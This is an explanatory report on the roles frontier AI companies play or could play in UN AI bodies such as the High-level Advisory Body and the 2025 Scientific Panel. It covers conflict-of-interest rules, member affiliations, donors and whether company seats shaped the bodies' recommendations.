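# Roles proposed for frontier AI companies in new international AI bodies

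## International AI bodies and the ways a company can take part

An intergovernmental body is an organisation or forum in which states are the members and make the decisions. Examples include the United Nations (UN) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. Such bodies have only recently taken up AI. Since 2023 the UN has set up a temporary council of advisers (the High-level Advisory Body on AI, or Advisory Body), a standing group of 40 experts (the Scientific Panel) and a yearly conference (the Global Dialogue). There are also proposals for an "IAEA for AI", an agency that would inspect advanced AI work.

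International AI bodies all need to know what the most capable AI systems can do. Many of the people who know this best work for frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Their expertise is hard to find elsewhere, but their employers have a commercial interest in what an international body concludes. The body therefore needs a way to use the expertise without letting a company decide the conclusions. How well it can do so depends largely on the role that the company, or someone who works for it, takes.

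### The parts of an international body

Most intergovernmental bodies have the same few parts, though the names vary. The plenary, a meeting of all member states, sets the rules and makes the main decisions. Because it meets rarely, a smaller board or bureau runs the body between meetings, and in some organisations the board also decides how to spend money. The secretariat is the paid staff, who organise meetings and often write the papers that delegates read before they decide. Some bodies add a scientific panel, which assesses evidence, or a consultative forum, where governments hear from companies, academics and campaigners without any duty to act on what they say.

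International AI bodies are usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the former UN negotiator Oweke explains that governments help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write. A plenary of states also sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. The process is slow, with each cycle taking six to seven years.

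The UN divided the work differently for AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, lets states appoint the Panel's members but gives them no power to approve its reports. The Panel elects two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, and a secretariat supports it. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The resolution also left the rules of procedure open, so the Panel has to write them itself, as Oweke pointed out. This means that members who work for technology firms belong to the body that drafts the rules on handling ties to those firms.

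An international AI body can have one group write its reports and another approve them. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes a plan in which experts would draft the report and a separate advisory council could amend its language and approve the full text, by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. Under a plan like that, a company scientist could write a chapter but have no vote on the final wording.

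### What companies hold that governments lack

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put the private sector's share of notable AI models in 2025 at 91 per cent. Firms therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new capabilities. Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models. The law compels some disclosures, but government experts mainly get the test data that developers choose to share. Some newer tests examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, and trusted outside evaluators would need deeper access to closed models to run them. Most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to keep up.

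The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) cited the "information asymmetries" between companies with expensive AI labs and everyone else as a reason to create a scientific panel.

An international body that gives a seat to a company scientist gains that person's know-how, but may gain nothing else. A scientist who has tested many models can tell a committee which published tests deserve trust, but cannot provide the company's unpublished results, computing power or access to its model unless the company agrees.

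### The roles

Council members write policy advice, while scientific panel members write an assessment of the evidence, usually without recommending policy. Reviewers comment on drafts written by other people. An expert roster is a list of vetted outsiders whom a body can call on for particular tasks. In a secondment, a company lends an employee to the body for a fixed period.

Observer status is a standing right to attend, and usually to speak, without a vote. Accreditation is narrower, since the organisers check an organisation and admit it to only one meeting or process. A company can also get a vote, most plausibly through a voting constituency, a group of similar participants that together fills one or more seats on a board. A standards partner sends engineers to help write technical standards, for instance on how to measure what a model can do. An inspected party is a company that must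 open its records or premises to an inspector.

Four questions tell these roles apart. The table gives the usual answers, and a particular body can depart from them.

| Role | Who selects the person? | For whom does she speak? | What may she read and draft? | Does she vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council member | The head of the organisation, or states | Herself | Reads working papers; drafts the advice | On the council's own text |
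| Scientific panel member | States, often from a shortlist | Herself | Reads and drafts the assessment | Only within the panel |
| Reviewer | The authors or the secretariat | Usually herself | Reads a draft; writes comments | No |
| Roster expert | The secretariat, after vetting | Herself | Reads and writes what the task needs | No |
| Staff on loan | Her employer offers, the body accepts | The body | Reads internal papers; drafts for the body | No |
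| Observer or accredited participant | Her company, once the organisers admit it | Her company | Reads meeting papers; submits statements | No |
| Board member for a constituency | The constituency | The constituency | Reads board papers; proposes decisions | Yes |
| Standards partner | Her company or a national standards organisation | Whoever sent her | Reads and drafts technical text | Depends on the standards organisation |
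| Inspected party | Her company, or the inspectors who ask for her | Her company | Supplies records; may answer the findings | No |

### Personal and representative capacity

There are two technical terms for the table's second question, for whom the person speaks. Someone who serves in a personal capacity speaks as an individual, not for an employer or government, while someone who serves in a representative capacity takes part on behalf of an organisation and under its instructions.

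Members of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity. The UN's other AI body, the Global Dialogue, excludes individuals acting solely in that capacity but lets companies attend once the organisers have accredited them, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an event notice for the first session. AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), in which business groups asked for supportive policy and wider access to computing power and data, is typical of what participants write when they represent organisations. Readers know whose interests such a text serves and can discount it accordingly.

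Appointing a company scientist to a panel in her personal capacity requires more trust, because she keeps her salary, her duty to protect her employer's secrets, and probably her shares. Her employer may not instruct her, but that does not change what she stands to gain or lose. Her membership also does not commit the company to anything. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, for example, noted that its report implied no endorsement by the organisations its members came from. A body that wants a promise from a company therefore needs a representative with the authority to make one.

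### Independence, conflicts of interest and recusal

"Independence" has two meanings in this field, and people often conflate them. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Independence from industry means that companies cannot steer a body's findings through members, money or evidence, and independence from states means that governments cannot. A body can have one without the other. In the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which is a problem of independence from states whether or not any company influences the summary.

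States treated these two meanings very differently when they designed the Scientific Panel. By Oweke's account, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel and a larger one in nominating its members, and richer countries fiercely opposed any such role for governments. Protecting the Panel from big technology firms was widely popular. Yet four of the forty members work mainly for large US technology companies, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* list shows staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. The Panel's design does not include government review, one of the few outside checks on what a company scientist writes, and this may be a trade-off that the negotiators did not fully address.

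A single appointment can raise concerns about both company and government influence, because a state-owned company is hard to separate from the government. When the General Assembly approved the members of the AI panel in February 2026, Ukraine objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing his links with Russian institutions and a senior post at a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* describes the objection as one about a potential conflict of interest.

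Companies can also influence a body without having a seat on it. Tucker and colleagues observed that the Panel criticised developers for assessing their own systems but relied heavily on evidence from developers, or groups close to them, for its own claims about what AI can do. Removing every company employee from the Panel would not have changed this reliance.

A conflict of interest exists when a job, money or a personal tie could bias someone's judgement in their work for a body, whether or not it does. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers the study panels of a worldwide network of science academies, explains that appearances matter because allegations of bias can undermine a report even when the panel was fully competent. The European Union's (2025) rules for a scientific panel of its own require experts to declare any interest that "may reasonably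 be perceived to compromise" their independence, including relevant facts about close family, and to update the declaration when circumstances change.

A declaration of interests is a statement of the jobs, money and ties that could bias a person's judgement. Candidates for the UN's Scientific Panel must file one when they are nominated and keep it current if they join. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a public database, while the IPCC keeps its declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

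Recusal goes further than disclosure, because the person withdraws from the discussion or decision in which she has an interest. The UN General Assembly's resolution requires disclosure but not recusal, and Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to add a duty to recuse, with a committee to apply it. Recusal works best on narrow matters, such as a finding about one company's model. It is harder to apply when most of a report concerns the products of a few firms, since an employee of one of them might have to miss half the meeting.

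### One scientist in each role

Suppose a scientist at a frontier AI company tests how well models can break into computer networks. Her team's unpublished results are more worrying than anything in print. An international body is preparing a report on the same subject.

If she has a council seat, she reads the council's working papers and can argue for or against requiring companies to report such tests, for example. She has as much say over the recommendation as any other member, even though her employer would bear the cost.

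A company researcher on a scientific panel might help write the chapter on hacking. She knows that the published figures look too reassuring, but she cannot quote her team's results without permission. The UN's Panel also has a mandate to synthesise existing research, and a number that nobody else can check does not fit that mandate well. She can still warn her co-authors against relying on a weak test. If the panel has no recusal rule, she can also help word the sentence about her employer's model.

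A company expert who reviews a draft chapter can point out a weakness in it, but the authors can ignore her. Her comments may carry little weight: Bengio, McDermid and colleagues (2024) had full discretion over the content of the first international report on AI safety, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*. If the body calls her from a roster instead, she might spend a week on a single question about test design and never see the chapter.

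She would see far more during a year on loan to the secretariat, including early drafts, internal correspondence and perhaps confidential submissions from her employer's rivals. She would have no vote and would say little in public, but she would write papers that the voters read. At the end of the year, she would return to her company.

A company's representative who attends as an observer brings a statement that her managers have cleared, and she can reveal unpublished results if they have decided to release them. She can listen to the open debate but has to leave when the states begin to negotiate among themselves. At the second Global Dialogue, for example, the co-chairs will hold consultations between governments, taking into account what other participants have contributed. On a board with a company constituency, she would stay in the room and vote, perhaps on which testing projects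 to fund. She would have to follow the position that the constituency had agreed, and the other members could outvote her.

An AI company's technical expert would use her skill most directly on a standards committee. She could help decide how long a model gets to attempt a break-in, which tools it may use and what counts as success. Her company's models would later have to pass that test, so a small technical choice could benefit her employer considerably.

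If her company is the inspected party, she supplies information by answering the inspectors' questions. She learns what they found about her company and can dispute factual errors, but she makes no decisions. If the inspectors have legal power to demand records, this is the only role in which the unpublished results reach the body without her employer's consent. The roles on the council and the panel give her the most influence over the text, but they do not guarantee that the body sees those results.

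### Dates

- **October 2023.** The UN Secretary-General forms the Advisory Body.
- **September 2024.** The Advisory Body publishes its final report, which recommends a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. On 22 September the General Assembly agrees to create both, as part of an agreement called the Global Digital Compact.
- **August 2025.** On 26 August the General Assembly adopts the resolution that sets up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
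- **February 2026.** On 12 February the Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members for three years, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay vote against.
- **July 2026.** The Panel releases its preliminary report on 1 July, and the first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The think-tank account in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* has all 193 UN member states at the table with companies and civil society; the count in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* is lower, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations.
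- **September 2026.** The Dialogue's co-chairs publish their summary of the Geneva meeting.
- **September 2027.** The General Assembly, in its eighty-second session, reviews the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives this date, and 3 and 4 May 2027 for the second Dialogue, in New York.

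## A seat on an advisory council: the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI

Members of an advisory council help write recommendations that governments can ignore. Staff of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had this role on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which began work on 26 October 2023 and had 12 months to advise on how the world should govern AI. On launch day, Henshall (2023) pointed out in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* that the group would have little power itself but could shape a future UN agency for AI. Such an agency might inspect some of the members' employers.

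### The terms of reference

Under the terms of reference reprinted in the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the members, drawing on nominations from member states and a public call for candidates. An early UN notice, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, described a body of up to 32 experts. The UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports more than 2,000 nominations and a final membership of 39 people from 33 countries.

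The terms provided for 38 members from governments, companies, civil society and universities, plus a secretary who was also a member. The secretary was Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, whose office housed the secretariat. All members served in their personal capacity. Two co-chairs and an executive committee led the work, and the committee had to include every stakeholder group. This rule guaranteed the private sector a seat on the committee but did not reserve it for a frontier AI company. Outside donors paid for the work.

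One clause in the Body's terms required it to respect "industry prerogatives" in the governance of AI, along with national and regional ones. The terms did not explain which rights belong to companies. The clause could mean that the Body should not duplicate the industry's own standards work, or that some decisions about AI belong to companies and a UN council should not interfere with them. It may be little more than diplomatic courtesy, since it also protects governments. It did not rule out strong institutions, because the Body was also invited, in the same document, to make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency.

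### The company members

Five of the 39 members worked for technology companies when Guterres appointed them, based on the posts listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google's parent company, Alphabet, was co-chair. The others were Mira Murati, chief technology officer of OpenAI; Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft; Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony; and Nazneen Rajani, a lead researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models.

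Their share was about 13 per cent. Counting only Google and OpenAI, the two that were clearly frontier AI companies, it was 5 per cent, or 8 per cent with Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor. No one from Anthropic, Meta or any Chinese AI company sat on the Body, and both members from China were academics. Academics were the largest group, and at least seven members held posts in national governments.

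A wider definition of industry adds three members and raises the share to 8 of 39, or about a fifth. Ian Bremmer ran Eurasia Group, a consultancy on political risk. Sharad Sharma had co-founded iSPIRT, a foundation that promotes India's software industry. The UN described Jaan Tallinn only as co-founder of a research centre in Cambridge, a title that gave little indication of his financial interests. He was also a technology investor who had led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

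The co-chair's post probably mattered more than the head count. Manyika shared it with Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the list, describes her as a former secretary of state. So for much of the Body's existence, one co-chair was a serving Google executive and the other had left government.

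The UN has since gone further. In 2026 the news site Common Dreams reported that the UN and its telecommunications agency were convening a new council, the AI for Good Global Commission. The chief executive of Salesforce co-chairs it with the president of Rwanda, and the members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, Microsoft's president and a co-founder of Anthropic. It is at least plausible that someone in Crampton's or Rajani's position could speak about AI policy purely as an individual, but it is hard to see how a chief executive could.

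### Interests and donors

The terms of reference did not require members to declare their interests or to step aside when their employer's business came up. The UN published each member's job but no shareholdings, consultancies or other ties. The final report listed members without their employers, so its list did not show that one co-chair worked for Google. The UN may have collected declarations privately, but it did not publish them with the roster or the report.

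Campaigners wanted stricter rules for the Scientific Panel that followed. In April 2025, civil society groups asked for safeguards against corporate capture and domination by states. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) demanded continued disclosure of financial, professional and personal interests after nomination. The Panel's rules include this duty.

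The Body was more open about its donors. It thanked eleven governments, the European Union, the organisation of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network Fund, but did not say how much each had given. No AI company was on the list. Four of the donor governments (Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) also had an official or legislator among the members, so money was a more obvious route to influence for states than for AI companies. The Omidyar fund's wealth does come from the technology industry, through the founder of eBay. Tucker and colleagues, including Virginia Dignum, who had sat on the Advisory Body, later objected to a similar mix of donors behind the Scientific Panel (three rich governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth).

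### How the members worked

The best public account of the discussions is the United Nations transcript *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*, from an informal meeting with reporters at Davos in January 2024, after the interim report. Manyika estimated that members had held 400 meetings in just over two months. They had split into working groups on opportunities, risks and governance. Guterres said he had given no instructions about the result, and Manyika recalled only a request to be independent, ambitious and bold.

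When reporters asked what the members had disagreed about, Manyika first said that members from poorer countries tended to be hopeful about AI but worried about exclusion. Members had also argued briefly about whether to concentrate on present harms or long-term risks. A third disagreement was over whether to propose a particular kind of institution at once or to settle first what it should do. Manyika named Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who was then at Stanford University, as one of the most thoughtful participants in that debate. Schaake confirmed that she had urged modesty because she thought it would be inappropriate to claim after six weeks to know how to govern AI globally. Her opponents had feared that nobody would care about a report without a firm proposal. The interim report listed seven functions but proposed no institution to carry them out.

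Kitano told the reporters that members spoke as individuals, not for their organisations. He said that he and several colleagues also sat on other AI bodies, including groups at the OECD. Manyika was vice-chair of a committee advising the US president. Kitano saw this overlap as a strength, because members knew what other groups were discussing and he saw opinion converging. But everyone at Davos had a reason to describe the discussions as harmonious. The convergence may also be partly due to the same people attending every meeting, and large companies can afford to send someone to all of them.

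The company members contributed their judgement and general know-how, but do not seem to have brought much private information. The final report relied on a survey of 348 experts for evidence on risk and a survey of about 120 for evidence on benefits. The Body also held 18 workshops with more than 500 participants and received over 250 written submissions. A footnote mentions an unnamed company in a developing country that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run. But the report has no unpublished safety tests from Google or OpenAI, although a senior executive of each was a member.

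### What the seven recommendations would have companies do

The Body's first recommendation was a scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts serving in their personal capacity. It suggested that states could nominate candidates and that candidates could also nominate themselves, so a company researcher could have applied without any government's support. For the actual panel, however, the Secretary-General proposed the candidates. The Body also worried that fundamental research had moved into corporations and might follow their financial interests, and it hoped the panel would encourage more research in public institutions.

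The second proposal, a policy dialogue, was to meet twice a year. States would lead the first part of each session, on their national approaches. The second part would draw on outside expertise, "in particular, technology companies and civil society representatives". Companies could also join workshops on subjects such as when to report AI incidents, or how to use competition law against concentrations of power among technology companies. There they would be advising on rules aimed at themselves, but they would speak openly as interested parties and have no part in any decision.

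#### The standards exchange

The third proposal, an AI standards exchange, would have given companies a more technical role. The main international standards organisations had gone from 3 AI standards in 2018 to 117 by June 2024, but there were still no agreed definitions of common terms such as fairness, safety and transparency. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, debate their quality, and identify gaps, but it would not write standards itself. Its members would represent standards organisations, technology companies, civil society and the scientific panel.

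Company staff would thus attend on their employers' behalf. The Body did not explain how many seats each group would get or who would settle a dispute over a definition. This omission is serious because the Body expected that an international agency could one day monitor companies against formal safety standards. In that case, companies would have helped decide, years earlier, what counts as safe and how to measure it.

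#### The global fund

In the fifth proposal, a global fund for AI, companies would mainly be donors. The fund would help countries that cannot afford the basics of AI development. It might pay for shared computers to train small and medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language. It might also pay for data sets that no company has a commercial reason to collect. Besides money, companies could provide training, staff time, computing power, models and data, either free or below the market price. An independent board that included the private sector would oversee the fund.

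The Body estimated that $350 million to $1 billion a year was needed, including in-kind contributions. This was less than 1 per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023, but there was little reason to expect large contributions from companies. An existing fund for the UN's development goals had given UN agencies $223 million since 2017. The private sector had contributed $83,155 to that fund in that time, and nothing in 2023.

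Gifts in kind could also make countries dependent on the companies that give them. In Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, critics argue that a UN fund could widen access to AI while leaving countries reliant on the corporations that control the infrastructure. The Body, however, wanted the fund to loosen the hold of a few technology companies. The outcome would probably depend on what companies gave. A country can keep using a donated data set on its own, but free computing time on a company's cloud service runs out, and the country may then start paying for more.

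#### The other proposals

Companies have smaller parts in the remaining three recommendations. They could contribute to a network of training centres, which would also offer people from poorer countries fellowships inside technology companies. A framework for AI training data would produce model contracts and common principles instead of binding law. This is the only proposal for which the Body explicitly asked for a design that prevents capture by commercial interests. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would reach out to companies, among others. The Body suggested that UN agencies lend the office some of its staff, but did not suggest that companies do so.

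Together, the seven proposals would give companies many chances to speak and contribute, but would not oblige them to do anything. Even sharing information about serious AI incidents, which the Body wanted the policy dialogue to encourage, would be voluntary.

### Why the Body did not recommend an agency

The terms of reference had invited a plan for a new international agency, and the Body responded with several pages of reflections. It reported that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. People it consulted had also argued that states would have to take on treaty obligations before any institution could enforce them. The Body concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

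The Body also doubted the comparison with nuclear power. The IAEA offers states help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for guarantees that they will not build weapons. This bargain is possible because nuclear energy depends on specific materials, states control much of the supply, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. The Body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor difficult to hide, and noted that the most powerful AI capabilities are spread across companies as well as states. Civil aviation was another imperfect model, because civilian and military aircraft are much easier to separate than civilian and military AI. Still, the Body saw something to learn from how aviation uses expertise, with experts from industry and government developing safety standards together and restrictions on market access enforcing them.

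The Body left the door open. It named three developments that might justify a formal process to create an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that no one can control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that no one can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which the Body said did not exist in 2024.

An agency could then set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights, investigate incidents, and verify that states and companies meet their international obligations. It could also coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses of AI.

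The Body recognised that waiting for a threat to appear might mean responding too late. It therefore proposed that experts keep watch, with the scientific panel commissioning research and states deciding whether to act. But the developer of an uncontrollable system would probably be the first to know about it, and none of the seven recommendations would require a company to report one. The plan for deciding when to create an agency therefore relied on the goodwill of the companies the agency would supervise. The Body had warned against relying on "the benevolence of a handful of technology companies" in its *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), although that warning was about sharing the benefits of AI.

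### Did the company seats shape the outcome?

There is a reasonable case that frontier AI companies influenced the Body's recommendations. They had an obvious interest in avoiding an international inspector, and the Body did not propose one. A Google executive co-chaired it, with no published declaration of his interests. In the consultations on the interim report, private-sector participants often stressed clear policies and the use of existing regulation to keep AI markets competitive, while some of the international and civil society organisations wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". On this point, the final report was closer to what the companies had asked for.

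But several passages in the final report are hard to reconcile with company control. The Body wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry "cannot be justified", and that leaving governance to a few developers, or to the countries that host them, would be deeply unfair. These statements impose no duties on companies, so they are weaker evidence than what the Body wrote about the direction of the whole field. It described one future in which fewer and fewer corporations develop ever larger models, and another in which many small and medium-sized models work together, and said it wanted to make the second more likely. That goal conflicts with the business plans of both Google and OpenAI.

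Some critics find even this too mild. The Tech Policy Press article on concentration credits the Scientific Panel, the Advisory Body's successor, with confronting the economics and politics of AI more directly than earlier UN documents had. The Panel has no members in leadership posts at Google or OpenAI comparable to those held by Advisory Body members, but it does include company employees, so their presence alone cannot explain the earlier documents' milder tone.

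The company members did not all want the same thing either. Hugging Face depends on openly available models, while OpenAI kept its best models closed. On openness, the Body criticised companies that exaggerate how open their models are and asked the scientific panel to define several degrees of openness. It also adopted its report by "majority consensus", so the five company employees could not have blocked a recommendation that most others supported. They could still have had influence, since a respected co-chair can persuade people without a veto. But the only member identified in the Davos transcript as arguing for delay on the form of an institution was Schaake, who did not work for a company.

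States' reluctance is the better-supported explanation for the missing agency. The Body reported this reluctance without saying which governments had objected, but states' later decisions fit its account. They took up the scientific panel and the dialogue, but made the dialogue yearly instead of twice-yearly. In 2026 the United States, home to most frontier AI companies, voted against appointing the panel's members. These decisions were not independent of the Body's report, which the negotiators had in front of them. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) credits the seven recommendations with inspiring states as they adopted the Global Digital Compact. A bolder report might have produced a bolder agreement, but governments unwilling to hold two meetings a year seem unlikely to have funded an inspectorate.

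Companies may also have influenced the governments themselves. Abeba Birhane, another former member of the Advisory Body, helped produce the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which identifies 27 patterns by which companies turn regulation and public bodies to their own interests. The researchers looked for these patterns in 100 articles published around four major events. Their study does not show that anyone captured the Advisory Body, but a company can try to influence a government at home without a council seat. If lobbying was partly why states had so little interest in an agency, the Body could have reported the states' views accurately and still passed on the companies' preferences.

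The published record is not enough to determine how much influence the company members had. It contains no successive drafts, minutes or votes, and no list of who disagreed with which recommendation. It also does not show whether Manyika or Murati left the room when the members discussed an agency that could have inspected Google and OpenAI.

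## A company scientist on a scientific panel: the UN panel of 2025

The UN's Scientific Panel on AI followed the Advisory Body but has a narrower task. Its 40 members assess evidence and leave policy to governments. A company scientist on the Panel cannot use its reports to argue for or against an international inspector, but she can influence what governments believe about the dangers of her employer's products. Those beliefs will probably affect whether governments want an inspector.

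### What the resolution requires

The UN General Assembly's August 2025 resolution covers membership in its first three paragraphs and donations in its eleventh. Panel members serve in their personal capacity. They must produce one summary report a year and can add shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. Military AI is outside their mandate.

The resolution's second paragraph requires candidates and members to declare financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, both at nomination and during the term. The resolution does not specify who reads the declarations, whether they are published, or what happens if a member declares a serious conflict. The Panel may also consult outside experts informally, and the duty does not cover them, so a company scientist who advised a working group by email would not have to declare anything.

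The third paragraph allows no more than two of the people selected to share a nationality or an affiliation. It bars employees of the UN system but not employees of companies such as Google. According to Oweke, states excluded UN staff to keep the Panel out of the competition among UN agencies for donors and for a role in AI policy.

The limit on affiliations does little to limit industry's overall presence. Twenty companies with two employees each could fill the Panel without breaking the limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had suggested allowing at most three industry-linked experts in any working group and creating a separate council for industry's advice. The UN's limit also applies only when members are selected, and their terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. If a professor on the Panel took a job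 at a frontier AI company in 2027, the resolution would require her only to update her declaration, not to leave.

The resolution encourages donations from states, foundations and the private sector, as long as the contributions are public. Donations matter a great deal because the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "within existing resources". An AI company could be a donor. The Panel's July 2026 report listed only four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

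### How disclosure became compulsory

Several of these rules were missing from an earlier draft. Revision 2 of the UN General Assembly text only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. Revision 3, in June 2025, required them to, and that requirement stayed. Revision 4, in July, replaced a limit on nationality with one on affiliation, and the final text has both.

| Text | Disclosure of interests | Limit on selected members | UN employees | Donations |
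|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 2 | Encouraged | None | Eligible | No duty to make them public |
| Revision 3 | Required | Two per nationality | Excluded | Public |
| Revision 4 | Required | Two per affiliation | Excluded | Public |
| Final resolution | Required | Two per nationality or affiliation | Excluded | Public |

The negotiators also removed the words "actual, potential and perceived", which described the conflicts to be declared in revision 2. From revision 3 onwards, the text refers only to "all conflicts of interest". The clause still covers interests that "may affect" a member's impartiality, so the difference may be small. But a scientist who is sure that her shares do not influence her could now more easily conclude that she has nothing to declare.

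It is not clear who pressed for the stronger verb, because the drafts do not attribute changes to particular states. The best evidence is Oweke's recollection of wide agreement on protecting the Panel from big technology companies. If he is right, the change may have met little resistance. Campaigners may also have helped. The civil society letter asking for continued disclosure dates from April 2025, about two months before revision 3, though the timing is only weak evidence that it had an effect.

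### Selection and the vote

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about 1 in 65 got a place. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General Guterres then recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men. The published criteria covered expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, and gave due consideration to nominations from states. They did not include a candidate's commercial ties.

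States usually approve UN appointments of this kind without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. She said her government would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. American allies in Europe and Asia still voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

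The American objection was about the UN's authority and the influence of other states, and had little to do with companies. The complaint about transparency has more substance, and critics with very different politics made a similar one five months later. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United Kingdom called trust in the Panel's independence essential to its legitimacy. The only member whom a state is reported to have opposed by name was the Russian one, Andrei Neznamov, and Ukraine abstained on the whole list because of him. The scientists from American technology companies do not seem to have caused a similar dispute.

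### How many members have company ties?

The United Nations publishes a short biography of each member. According to these biographies, 5 members have ties under a narrow definition and 11 under a wide one.

| Tie to a company | Members | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Works for a large company | Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce), Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
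| Is an executive or partner at a smaller firm | Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Founded a company but has a main post elsewhere | Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions), Jian Wang (Alibaba Cloud) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

Counted narrowly, the share of Panel members who work for technology companies is almost the same as on the Advisory Body, where 5 of 39 members did. But neither of the Panel's co-chairs works for one. Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Maria Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler.

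Of the four scientists from American companies, Barral sits on the Panel as a French national, Tadesse as an Ethiopian, Nickel as a German and Savarese as an Italian. The two US members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are academics. The limit of two people per nationality therefore doesn't restrict how many American companies have scientists on the Panel, even though these companies lead the industry.

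OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have nobody on the list. Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies usually named first among frontier developers to have a member. The company employees on the Panel do not necessarily have the most relevant knowledge. Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation, and Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems. Of the five biographies, only Nickel's mentions frontier AI. He leads research at Meta on its alignment and democratic governance. The biographies are only a sentence or two long, so they may leave out much of what these members know. But the Panel may have accepted the conflicts of interest that come with company employees without getting many people who test the most dangerous capabilities.

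The biographies also give little information about financial ties to companies. Lior Rokach's refers to his "entrepreneurial impact" and Leslie Teo's to his seats on several boards, but neither names a company. Two biographies mention public research grants, but none lists shareholdings or grants from companies. The omission matters for the academics too because, as Oweke pointed out, industry pays for a large share of AI research. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grant could have more to lose than an employee who can easily find another job.

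### The criticism of July 2026

A week after the Panel released its first report, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that it had not shown how its independence works in practice. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity. (The outlet disclosed that it had itself received money from the Omidyar Network.)

Their simplest complaint was about disclosure. The UN requires members to declare their interests but has not published the individual declarations. The report names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and does not separate money from in-kind help. This may satisfy a narrow reading of the resolution, which requires contributions to be made public but does not mention their size. Readers still cannot tell whether one donor paid for most of the work.

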